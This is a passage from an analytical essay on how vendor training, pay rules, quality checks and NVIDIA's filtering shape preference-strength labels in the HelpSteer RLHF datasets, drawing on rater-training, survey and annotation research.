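Annotators at a single vendor also differ. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable individual annotators are and finds large differences within HelpSteer2. Reliability isn't the same as preference strength, but if people at one firm vary this much in reliability, they may well also vary in how readily they choose "much better".

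Another useful comparison would be a dataset collected by one vendor in several countries, such as Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). A single labelling platform, which the paper's appendix on data collection doesn't name, recruited 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Differences between those groups can't come from a change of vendor, but they could come from pay, because the vendor set hourly rates from $28 to $90 according to country and education. The project also asked people for their own opinions instead of giving them a rubric, so its results might not apply to annotators who follow NVIDIA's guidelines.

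### Which explanations survive

The evidence rules out the simplest explanations. Scale AI's annotators don't always judge strongly, ShareGPT prompts don't always produce hedged labels, and American annotators have produced both strong and hedged labels. A vendor effect is still possible if it was specific to the project. Scale AI may have encouraged strong judgements in HelpSteer3 but not in HelpSteer2, or Translated may have encouraged caution.

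Factors other than the vendor could also explain all five histograms. HelpSteer2 could have a single peak because most of its pairs compared related models, an explanation that has some support because NVIDIA documented the change of models. Multilingual could have a single peak because its prompts were easy, but the evidence for this is mainly NVIDIA's reading of short explanations. Language and East Asian response habits could also have contributed to the Multilingual peak.

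A vendor effect in HelpSteer3 is plausible, but the histograms are weak evidence for it because NVIDIA divided the work by subject and language rather than randomly. Scale AI's staff also decided which English prompts counted as STEM.

The Multilingual subset contains about 800 Spanish pairs labelled by Translated's annotators, and Scale AI already had annotators in Mexico and Argentina on the project. If some of them had labelled even a small share of the same pairs, NVIDIA could have compared the two firms on identical answers in the same language.

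## How guidelines and training set the meaning of "slightly" and "much" better

Scale AI and Translated worked from nearly the same written guidelines for HelpSteer3. If their annotators had different cut points, the cause must lie outside those guidelines or in what they leave open. NVIDIA's guidelines leave a lot open because they specify one strength label for some pairs but allow two for others, and a vendor's trainers have to tell annotators which to choose.

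### NVIDIA's two rulebooks

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues defined preference strength mainly by the kind of fault that separated the two answers. For HelpSteer3, they based it on the difference between the answers' helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 ("not helpful") to 5 ("perfectly helpful").

| Label | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | No difference in instruction following or correctness | Helpfulness ratings differ by 0 or 1 |
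| Better | One answer is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate | Helpfulness ratings differ by 1 or 2 |
| Much better | One answer is correct and the other isn't, or only one follows all the instructions | Helpfulness ratings differ by 2 or more |

The same pair of answers can get different labels under the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 rules. Suppose a user asks for a weekend itinerary in Lisbon and gets two good ones, but one lists the wrong opening hours for a museum. The HelpSteer2 rules don't allow "slightly better" here because the answers differ in correctness. A strict trainer could even insist on "much better", since one answer is correct and the other isn't. Under the HelpSteer3 rules, an annotator might rate the itineraries 5 and 4 and choose "slightly better".

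NVIDIA changed other wording in the guidelines too. In HelpSteer2, a correct answer could count as "better" than another correct answer if it was clearer. In HelpSteer3, it has to be "significantly" clearer. An entirely correct answer now counts as "much better" only if the other answer has a "major mistake". These changes should have produced weaker labels, but Scale AI's labels were stronger in HelpSteer3.

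The helpfulness rule may have had the opposite effect. In HelpSteer2, nearly all "much better" labels went to pairs whose helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4. HelpSteer3 allows the label when the ratings differ by at least 2, so annotators who followed the new rule may have lowered their threshold for "much better". It's hard to tell by how much, because the HelpSteer2 figure describes labels combined from three annotators. A combined label is "much better" only if at least two annotators chose "much better" and the third chose at least "better", so individual annotators may have used "much better" for smaller differences quite often.

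The new rule could therefore explain some of the change at Scale AI between the two projects, even if training stayed the same. It can't by itself explain why Translated's labels looked different, because Translated had the same rule.

### Gaps of exactly one or two

Helpfulness ratings are whole numbers, so two answers can differ by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. A difference of 0 means "slightly better", and a difference of 3 or 4 means "much better". But a difference of 1 fits both "slightly better" and "better", and a difference of 2 fits both "better" and "much better".

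The guidelines also describe each label in words, which settles some of these cases. In the Euro 2024 example, an annotator who rates the Spain answer 3 and the England answer 1 can choose "better" or "much better". The description of "much better" mentions an entirely correct answer beating one with a major mistake, but the Spain answer has the wrong date and city, so "better" seems the safer choice. The descriptions are less useful for the Lisbon itineraries. "Slightly better" is for minor differences and "better" is for clearly better answers, and wrong opening hours could fit either description.

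To see how much this matters, suppose that 25% of pairs have a difference of 0, 35% have a difference of 1, 25% have a difference of 2, 10% have a difference of 3 and 5% have a difference of 4. These shares are invented, though in HelpSteer2 about 27% of pairs did have equal helpfulness ratings. A vendor's trainers could settle the open cases in four ways:

| Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
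|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Better | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Slightly better | Much better | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Better | Better | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Better | Much better | 25% | 35% | 40% |

Under the first custom, 30% of labels are −1, another 30% are 1, and fewer are further from zero. When NVIDIA combines the labels, some conflicting slight preferences become zeros, which fills in the middle and leaves a single peak. Under the third custom, 30% of labels are −2 and another 30% are 2, so the histogram has two peaks. These are roughly the two shapes in HelpSteer3, and two vendors could produce them even if they agreed on every answer's helpfulness rating and followed the same numerical rule.

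That doesn't show that Scale AI and Translated had different customs. NVIDIA's annotators gave both kinds of rating, so it could check by comparing the labels each vendor gave to pairs with a difference of exactly 1.

Trainers can also change preference strength indirectly, through the helpfulness ratings. If they teach annotators to save 5 for flawless answers and to use 1 and 2 freely, the ratings will spread out and more pairs will qualify for "much better". This training also affects which pairs stay in the dataset, because an annotator who rates both answers 1 or 2 may choose "neither response is valid", and in HelpSteer3 a single such vote removes the pair.

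### How trainers pass on a custom

Annotators also learn from examples, so a trainer can teach a cut point without stating it. HelpSteer2's guidelines include one worked example for each strength. In the "slightly better" example, both answers explain photosynthesis correctly, but the winner has better formatting and a few more facts. In the "better" example, both answers are short paragraphs praising renewable energy, and the only reason given is that one "could consider" the first better for its additional information. If anything, the case for this winner is weaker than the case for the "slightly better" one. An annotator who studied these two examples might conclude that "better" doesn't require much, although the full guidelines contained more examples that may have corrected this impression.

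Examples can improve labelling more than detailed written rules do. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) tested instructions on 156 annotators at four labelling companies and 708 workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, who marked surgical instruments in images. Some received brief written instructions, some longer ones that covered unusual cases, and some the longer ones with pictures. The longer text made no significant difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors by 14% on Mechanical Turk and by as much as 52% at one of the companies. Examples may matter even more for preference strength, because "much better" has no physical outline as an instrument does. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who handle search dogs, likewise found that a written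 list of benchmarks wasn't enough for at least some raters.

Qualification tests also teach a custom, and they remove people who don't adopt it. For example, a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight might include four questions where the helpfulness difference is exactly 1 and the answer key says "better". A candidate who answers "slightly better" on those four and gets the rest right scores six and fails, despite following NVIDIA's numerical rule. The people who pass will mostly share the test writer's cut point, whether they learned it in the course or already used it.

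After that, reviewers can influence how annotators use the labels. NVIDIA requires HelpSteer3 annotators to open their explanation by restating the label, as in "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". HelpSteer2 annotators had more freedom, and 7.6% of their explanations never stated which answer was better. The fixed opening makes it easy to catch an annotator who clicked the wrong button. It also lets a reviewer quickly see the strength and ask why it isn't higher. Annotators who keep getting that question about "slightly better" will probably use the label less. The opening only repeats the annotator's choice, so it gives no guidance on where "slightly" ends.

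### What rater training does

Psychologists have studied rater training for decades, mostly with managers who rate employees. Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) combined the results of earlier experiments and sorted the training into four types, two of which closely resemble what a labelling firm might do.

Rater error training warns people about common mistakes, such as rating everyone too high (leniency) or crowding ratings into the middle of the scale (central tendency). Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard instead. *Teaching raters to see* describes how raters compare examples of different levels of performance, rate practice cases, get feedback on their ratings and discuss their reasoning.

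Frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) report an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations from the 1994 review and 0.50 from an update with more than four times as many studies. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

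"Accurate" here means close to an expert panel's scores, and researchers measure closeness in several ways. The update, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), found some of the largest gains on Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts'. A correlation doesn't change if a rater adds a point to every score or stretches all the scores away from the middle. Raters can therefore improve a lot on this measure by getting better at telling good work from bad, even if they use the scale differently from the experts.

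Training can also make raters stricter or more lenient. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2008 study of medical school examiners. Some took a half-day course in which they marked live and recorded performances and discussed them until they agreed. In the exam that followed, the untrained examiners gave higher marks than the trained ones. The course apparently made examiners stricter, but the higher marks weren't necessarily less accurate.

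Thampy and colleagues reviewed 20 studies. Some reported modest gains in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change or just stricter marking. The benefits were clearest for borderline performances. If the same holds for preference labels, training should matter most for pairs like the Lisbon itineraries, which sit on the boundary between two labels.

Results in other fields are mixed as well. *Grant Peer Review* found that a brief course on the meaning of each score made both new and experienced reviewers of research proposals more consistent with one another. But in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they judged suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect.

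According to *The effects of frame-of-reference and rater error training* (1990), rater error training introduces "biased response sets", teaching people to favour certain parts of the scale. A vendor that tells annotators to stop hedging is giving them a brief form of this training, aimed at central tendency, the habit of choosing middle ratings. The annotators may well move their labels towards the ends of the scale, even if they have not become better at judging the answers.

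### Five versions of one labelling task

Most of this research examines only the ratings. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) also trained models on the labels. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Only the layout and order of the questions differed. Each group judged the same 3,000 tweets, with three people per tweet, which produced 44,900 judgements across the five groups.

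The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, an early language model popular for classifying text, separately on each group's labels. They used 2,250 of the tweets for training and the other 750 for testing, and repeated the training ten times for each group. The accuracy figures below come from a test set that pooled labels from all five groups. Each figure averages the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

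| Version of the task | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 | 0.797 |
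| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 | 0.794 |

Group D found hate speech a quarter more often than group A, in the same tweets and with the same definition. A yes-or-no label has a single cut point, which here is how hateful a tweet must seem before someone says yes, and the layout evidently shifted it. Kern and colleagues suggest that people in group A may have ticked one box and moved on, and that people in groups D and E may have tired during their second pass, but they didn't test either idea.

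At least some of the difference between the groups' labels carried over to the models trained on them. For offensive language, group A's labels differed most from the other groups' labels, and the predictions of the model trained on them also differed most from those of the other models. Its agreement with the other four models was between 0.68 and 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. For hate speech, agreement between models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and no model stood out.

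The models also showed no advantage on test labels from their own groups, which is evidence against the idea that each model simply absorbed its group's habits. The differences in accuracy were small, about 0.02 to 0.03 between the best and worst versions.

Because assignment was random, recruitment can't explain the differences between the groups, as it could in HelpSteer3. But this experiment changed the layout of a task rather than the training, and its labels didn't record preference strength. The result makes it more plausible that training affects preference strength, but doesn't measure that effect.

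AI annotators have this problem too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models. They ran 12 versions of the task three times each, varying whether the model answered both questions together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

When a model repeated the same version, its labels barely changed (median agreement was 0.91). Between different versions, median agreement fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and version. Even among the six versions without a confidence question, the shares varied more than they had between the five human groups, by a factor of 1.4 for offensive language and 1.9 for hate speech. Asking both questions together made people label fewer tweets offensive, but on average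 it made the models label more. Reiter and colleagues didn't train any further models on these labels, so their study doesn't show whether such models would inherit the differences.

### Does training add accuracy or bias?

Training may correct strength labels rather than distort them. Vendors train annotators to apply the client's guidelines properly, and research on raters mostly shows that training helps. If trained annotators choose "much better" more often, perhaps untrained annotators were understating the differences between responses.

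That could be true, but high agreement among trained annotators isn't evidence for it. In the cut-point model, annotators at the same vendor agree on every pair, but vendors A and B disagree with each other on half the pairs. Neither vendor's agreement score shows which one has the right cut points.

Training can create a difference between firms. Suppose two firms each start with 100 untrained annotators whose upper cut points vary around 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The firms' averages will usually be within about 0.1 of each other, because individual differences largely average out. One firm then trains everyone to use 1.2, and the other trains everyone to use 1.8. Annotators within each firm now agree with one another far more, but the firms are 0.6 apart, and hiring more people won't close the gap.

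The usual agreement score has a further problem, which is that it can reward strong labels. NVIDIA uses quadratic-weighted kappa, in which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. If all annotators use each label equally often, it is

κ = 1 − D/(2V)

where D is the average squared difference between two annotators' labels for the same pair and V is the variance of all the labels. Spreading the labels out increases V, so kappa goes up even if D stays the same.

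Something like this seems to have happened in HelpSteer3, where annotators at the two firms apparently disagreed by about the same amount. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.896 for General and 0.857 for Multilingual, which makes Scale AI's annotators look more consistent, but the General labels are also more spread out. Putting the published standard deviations into the formula gives a D of roughly 1 for both subsets.

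These scores also describe the data after NVIDIA's filtering, which raises them a lot. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report that kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after filtering, and to 0.878 when they also dropped the zeros.

The objection is stronger when the client supplies the standard. If NVIDIA wrote an answer key that covered differences of exactly 1 and 2, and both vendors trained their annotators on it, the two firms' labels should become more similar. "Accurate" would then mean close to NVIDIA's key, and another client could reasonably set a different threshold for "much better".

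## How pay and quality control change the strength annotators report

When one answer is a single point more helpful than the other, NVIDIA's rules allow either "slightly better" or "better", and a vendor's trainers can tell annotators which to use. After training, annotators may label for months under the vendor's pay rules and checks. An annotator who loses work whenever a reviewer disagrees has good reason to enter the label the reviewer expects, whatever they think of the answers.

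Vendors rarely publish how they score strength labels, but it's possible to work out what different pay rules would encourage.

### How a pay rule can change a label

Suppose an annotator knows that a reviewer will label the same pair. The annotator is sure the reviewer will choose the strength "better", and thinks there is a 70% chance they will prefer the second answer (a 2 on NVIDIA's scale) and a 30% chance they will prefer the first (a −2).

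The vendor could deduct the square of the distance between the two labels from this annotator's pay, or pay a bonus only for an exact match. Alternatively, it could reward decisiveness by paying one point for "slightly better", two for "better" and three for "much better" if the reviewer prefers the same answer, and deducting those points otherwise.

| Annotator's label | Squared distance: average deduction | Exact match: chance of bonus | Decisiveness: average points |
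|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | 3.4 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Better (2) | 4.8 | 70% | 0.8 |
| Much better (3) | 8.2 | 0% | 1.2 |

The annotator does best by reporting "slightly better" under the squared-distance rule, "better" under the exact-match rule and "much better" under the decisiveness rule, even though they hold the same opinion of the answers and pick the same one each time.

Squared distance favours the middle of the scale because it penalises large misses heavily. Suppose an annotator favours the second answer. If the reviewer prefers the first, "better" loses 16 points and "slightly better" loses 9. If the reviewer also prefers the second, "better" loses nothing and "slightly better" loses 1. The annotator should hedge unless they are more than 87.5% sure which answer the reviewer will pick. Under the decisiveness rule, "much better" is the best choice once they are more than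 50% sure. With either rule, the strength label reflects the annotator's confidence about the reviewer more than the quality gap between the answers.

If a vendor's reviewers question "slightly better" more often than "much better", the vendor has a decisiveness rule in practice, even if it never wrote one down.

Scoring annotators by weighted kappa instead of raw distance would weaken the incentive to hedge. Kappa compares the actual distance with the distance expected by chance, and weaker labels reduce both. If all of the annotator's pairs were like this one, and the better response appeared equally often in each position, always saying "slightly better" would give a kappa of 0.32 with the reviewer. Always saying "better" would give 0.40, and always saying "much better" 0.37.

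Thinking about other people's answers can make workers more accurate. In an experiment published in 2011, researchers tested social and financial incentives on workers doing content analysis in an online labour market. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would respond and had money at stake. Perhaps predicting a colleague's answer makes people read more carefully. With strength labels, though, a worker could also predict colleagues' answers well just by learning that everyone at the firm says "better".

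Exam marking is a closer parallel, because markers give graded judgements that somebody checks. George Leckie and Jo-Anne Baird (2011) studied the monitoring of markers for England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. The markers showed central tendency, giving fewer very high and very low marks than the essays deserved. A squared-distance penalty would encourage the same pattern. But the study had no unmonitored markers for comparison, so the markers may have been just as cautious without monitoring.

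### Checking annotators when there is no right answer

A vendor that wants to pay for careful work has to detect it first, which is hard when reasonable people prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who pays attention to a share η of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. An expert labels some of the same pairs, and the chance that the two agree is

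½ + ½ηc, where c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Here p is the probability that an attentive annotator prefers the first answer, and pₑ is the same probability for the expert. If both are 70%, c is 0.16. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin on half the pairs agrees 54% of the time. To tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the vendor would need about 1,700 checks.

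Real preference data are usually less finely balanced than that. Using reward models to estimate p, Liu and colleagues calculated that three of four datasets, including one from the HelpSteer series, would need about 100 to 500 checks per annotator. This is a best case, because the calculation assumes the checker knows the true preference probabilities. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the vendor would have to pay experts to label the equivalent of about 10% to 50% of a week's pairs.

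Vendors can instead show annotators some pairs twice and check whether they make the same choice both times. If attentive annotators repeat 90% of their choices and a half-attentive annotator repeats 70%, the vendor needs only about 40 repeated pairs to tell them apart.

Real annotators may be less consistent than that. The Prolific participants who judged personalised chatbot answers repeated only about two-thirds of their choices. The repeat rate probably also depends on how close the two answers in a pair are, and the model leaves this out. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would also pass with a perfect score.

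Strength labels make this problem worse, because a vendor that paid annotators for giving the same label when they saw a comparison again would also be rewarding them for using fewer of the available labels. Liu and colleagues consider only which answer wins and leave graded labels to future work.

They also compare two ways to turn the checks into pay: a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and linear pay, which rises steadily with the score. In theory, linear pay works better. More checks make annotators more certain of passing at a given level of effort, so those on a fixed bonus can ease off until they are just above the threshold. If the client quadruples the number of checks, its loss from not being able to see effort directly falls to about a quarter with linear pay, but only to a little under half with a fixed bonus. For strength labels, linear pay has a drawback that the theory doesn't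 cover, because every disagreement with the checker lowers annotators' pay and gives them more reason to guess the checker's label.

Those results all come from mathematics and calculation, but much the same team ran an experiment in a second paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 90 people through Prolific to choose the safer of two answers in nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction telling them which answer to select.

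| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both | Accuracy on other pairs, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

People who passed the gold questions also did better on the rest, so these questions can help a vendor find careful workers. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. It also provides only weak evidence that disguised gold questions work better than obvious ones. The gap between people who passed and people who failed was 11 points in one group and 7 in the other, and with only seven ordinary pairs per person, the difference could easily be due to chance.

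How the researchers chose their gold questions matters more for preference strength. They recommend pairs that have a clear answer but otherwise resemble the normal work, and they find these by selecting the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. But a pair with an obvious winner usually has a large quality gap, so the expected label will often be "much better".

Annotators have a reason to exaggerate if the vendor grades strength as well as direction. An annotator might hesitate between "better" and "much better" on a pair that could be a gold question. If it is one, the expected label is probably "much better", and if it isn't, the choice doesn't affect their pay. Choosing "much better" is therefore in their interest even if only one pair in fifty is a gold question. A vendor could avoid this by grading only direction, or by including gold questions where experts agree that the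 difference is small.

### Deadlines and strain

Most of what outsiders know about working conditions comes from the workers. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints a September 2025 Guardian report by Varsha Bansal whose headline calls the people who rate Google's AI products "overworked, underpaid". Google hires these raters through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company. According to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, ten of them told The Guardian they worked in silos and faced tightening deadlines.

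Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg report based on interviews with workers at Appen and Accenture. The workers reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, at high speed and for as little as $14 an hour.

Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who blamed other workers rather than the firms. The user claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, and wrote that people tried to cheat the system and then complained about losing their accounts.

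This is all testimony from the ten people the Guardian spoke to, out of thousands, and unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a journalist. It's good evidence that some raters feel rushed, but it includes no labels, so it can't show how rushing affects the preference strength they report.

Hurrying could raise or lower the strength annotators report. Careless reading adds random error, which made labels stronger in the cut-point model. But a hurried annotator might default to "better", because it is at most one step from the label of any reviewer who picks the same winner. Trying to save effort on the written justification shouldn't affect the label much, at least in HelpSteer3, where Wang and colleagues asked for 10 to 50 words whatever the label.

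Keeping annotators from talking to each other might reduce vendor effects. Each annotator then keeps their own idea of "much better", and many of these individual differences average out. In a shared chat room, one answer from a project manager can change how hundreds of people label. Isolated annotators would produce noisier labels, but those labels might differ less, on average, from another firm's.

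Stress could also affect many annotators in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain changes annotators' emotions and attention, which in turn change their preferences. In one of their examples, 20% of labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of answer, so the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Hiring more people under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift, and checking whether annotators agree won't reveal it if they have all shifted in the same direction.

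Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

They chose these numbers for illustration and present the idea as a hypothesis to test. The evidence they cite about psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material. NVIDIA filtered unsafe prompts and answers out of HelpSteer3, so distressing content probably had little effect there, though annotators might have brought strain from other projects.

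Their main prediction, also about direction, is that strained annotators will prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, especially when the prompt involves distress. Whether strain makes annotators say "much" more often is a separate question, which a vendor could test cheaply by putting pairs in random order and comparing each annotator's labels from the start and end of a shift.

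### Keeping the annotators who agree

A vendor can change its labels by choosing which annotators to keep, even if none of them changes how they label. Suppose that when two responses are close in quality, 60 of its 100 annotators rate the preferred one "slightly better" and the other 40 rate it "better". If the vendor drops everyone who often disagrees with the majority, these pairs will no longer be labelled "better".

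*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts two projects from 2022 whose developers took very different approaches to annotation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested how often candidate annotators agreed with its researchers and generally turned down those who agreed less than 75% of the time. The researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and acknowledged in writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

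Anthropic chose its annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter the others by agreement. Its researchers hoped a larger, more varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. But they also discussed hard cases with annotators on Slack, so some of the researchers' own views probably influenced the annotators.

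As far as Coyne's account shows, neither project selected annotators for how they used strength labels. OpenAI's checks would mostly have removed annotators who picked different winners. Anthropic's approach would have left more of the differences between annotators in the data, including how readily they stated strong preferences.

Coyne argues that removing annotators who don't follow the developer's standard makes sense if their job is to apply that standard to new cases, but defeats the purpose if they are supposed to represent the public. NVIDIA's guidelines define "much better" in terms of helpfulness ratings, which puts HelpSteer3 closer to the first case. A developer that wanted to know how strongly ordinary users feel about an answer would lose that information by removing everyone who hedges.

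Instructions don't always say whose standards annotators should use. Coyne points out that OpenAI asked annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying the company's standards, the community's or their own. An annotator whose job depends on agreement will probably guess what the company wants.

Vendors can also filter annotators by consistency, which can change the data a lot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated identical or very similar material on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

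Filtering out inconsistent annotators can look neutral but push the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

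It's unclear whether the filtered ratings are better. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can rarely contradict themselves by 15 points, the study's threshold for inconsistency. Harsh annotators may therefore look consistent partly because they use less of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

A consistency filter could likewise favour annotators who give every winner the same strength label. But PluriHarms contains harm ratings of single prompts, so the 18.6% can't be used to estimate how many strength labels would change.

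### How NVIDIA's filter treats divided pairs

NVIDIA filters labels as well as annotators. It keeps only the three closest labels for each pair, and only if they span at most two points. The outcome for a pair that divides annotators therefore depends on how strongly they disagree and how many annotators there are.

| Individual labels | Labels NVIDIA keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 0 |
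| −2, 2, 2 | None | Pair deleted |
| −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Second answer slightly better |
| −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Second answer better |

When three annotators disagree about which response is better, the pair stays in the dataset only if all three say "slightly better", and it then appears as a 0 in the middle of the histogram. If a firm's annotators each say "slightly better" on 80% of these divided pairs, independently of one another, about 51% of the pairs stay in (0.8³). If they say it on 50%, only 12.5% do.

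So the released histograms exaggerate differences in strength between workforces. The filter raises the peak at 0 for a cautious workforce and leaves a gap there for a bold one. This may have contributed to the peak near 0 in Translated's subset, whether the annotators were cautious or the responses were close in quality. NVIDIA could check how much the filter matters by comparing the share of pairs it removed from each subset.

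With three labels per pair, this distorts the histogram but not the training data, because NVIDIA trains on neither the zeros nor the deleted pairs. Adding annotators can distort the training data too. When five people split three to two, NVIDIA may keep only the three labels that agree, and the pair then enters the training data as if the annotators had been unanimous.

The number of annotators can also change the strength of a label, even when everyone picks the same winner. If three annotators give 3, 3 and 1, the average is 2.33, which NVIDIA rounds to "better". If five give 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1, NVIDIA keeps only the three 3s, so the label is "much better".

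Taking the majority label can magnify a firm's habits. Suppose one firm's annotators say "much better" 60% of the time on certain pairs and "slightly better" the other 40%, while a second firm's annotators do the opposite. With five independent labels per pair, the majority label is "much better" 68% of the time at the first firm and 32% at the second, so a 20-point difference between individual annotators becomes a 36-point difference in the final labels. Real annotators also say "better", which would soften the effect. The effect also depends on the number of annotators per pair. Wang and colleagues asked Scale AI to use three to five in HelpSteer2, and a developer who allows that much variation should check that its vendors use the same number.

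### Why the agreement scores are so high

Removing outliers raised HelpSteer2's weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 (0.878 without the zeros). Wang and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the filter is an effective way to improve agreement, but it would produce high agreement from almost any labels.

The two-point limit would raise agreement even if the annotators weren't reading the answers. If three people each picked one of the six scores at random, their kappa would be 0. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 meet the limit, made up of 54 in which all three people favour the same answer and 6 that mix −1 and 1. Kappa among those 60 is 0.83, and it rises to 0.86 if the six mixed combinations, whose averages all round to 0, are also dropped.

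HelpSteer2's annotators were clearly not guessing. Their kappa was 0.489 before any filtering, and NVIDIA deleted only 10% of pairs because their labels spanned too many points, whereas random labels from three people would have led it to delete 72%. The unfiltered kappa and the deletion rate are much better evidence of quality than the kappa of 0.878 after filtering. HelpSteer3's filtered scores alone can't show how much recruitment and quality control contributed.

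NVIDIA's filtering also removes the main risk of labelling strongly, because it deletes pairs where annotators disagree about the winner. In unfiltered data, strong labels on those pairs do more harm than weak ones, because −3 and 3 are much further apart than −1 and 1.

For example, suppose a firm's annotators always agree on the winner but choose at random between "slightly better" and "better". Their kappa is 0.90. If the firm gets them to choose at random between "better" and "much better", their kappa rises to 0.96. They still agree on strength only half the time, but kappa rises because the labels favouring one response are now further from those favouring the other.

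Rearranging the formula for kappa gives an estimate of the average squared disagreement in each HelpSteer3 subset, (1 − κ) × 2 × variance:

| Subset | Weighted kappa | Variance of labels | Estimated squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 4.17 | 0.87 |
| STEM | 0.894 | 4.23 | 0.90 |
| Code | 0.897 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 2.89 | 0.83 |

Multilingual has the lowest kappa, but its estimate is slightly below those for General and STEM. These estimates are approximate because the published variances are for combined labels, and individual labels vary more. Adjusting for the averaging of three labels raises the estimates to about 0.93 for General and 0.91 for Multilingual, which leaves them just as close.

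A client that chose vendors by kappa could therefore pick Scale AI over Translated because Scale AI's labels were stronger, while believing that its annotators were more consistent. A vendor that knew this would have a reason to discourage annotators from choosing "slightly better". There is no published evidence that NVIDIA judged its vendors this way.

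## Evidence from survey firms, survey modes and crowdsourcing platforms

Survey researchers have had two organisations put the same questions to the same kind of people at about the same time, which NVIDIA didn't do. If the organisations themselves cause a difference in the answers, researchers call it a house effect, which is the closest precedent for a vendor effect.

### When two organisations ask the same question

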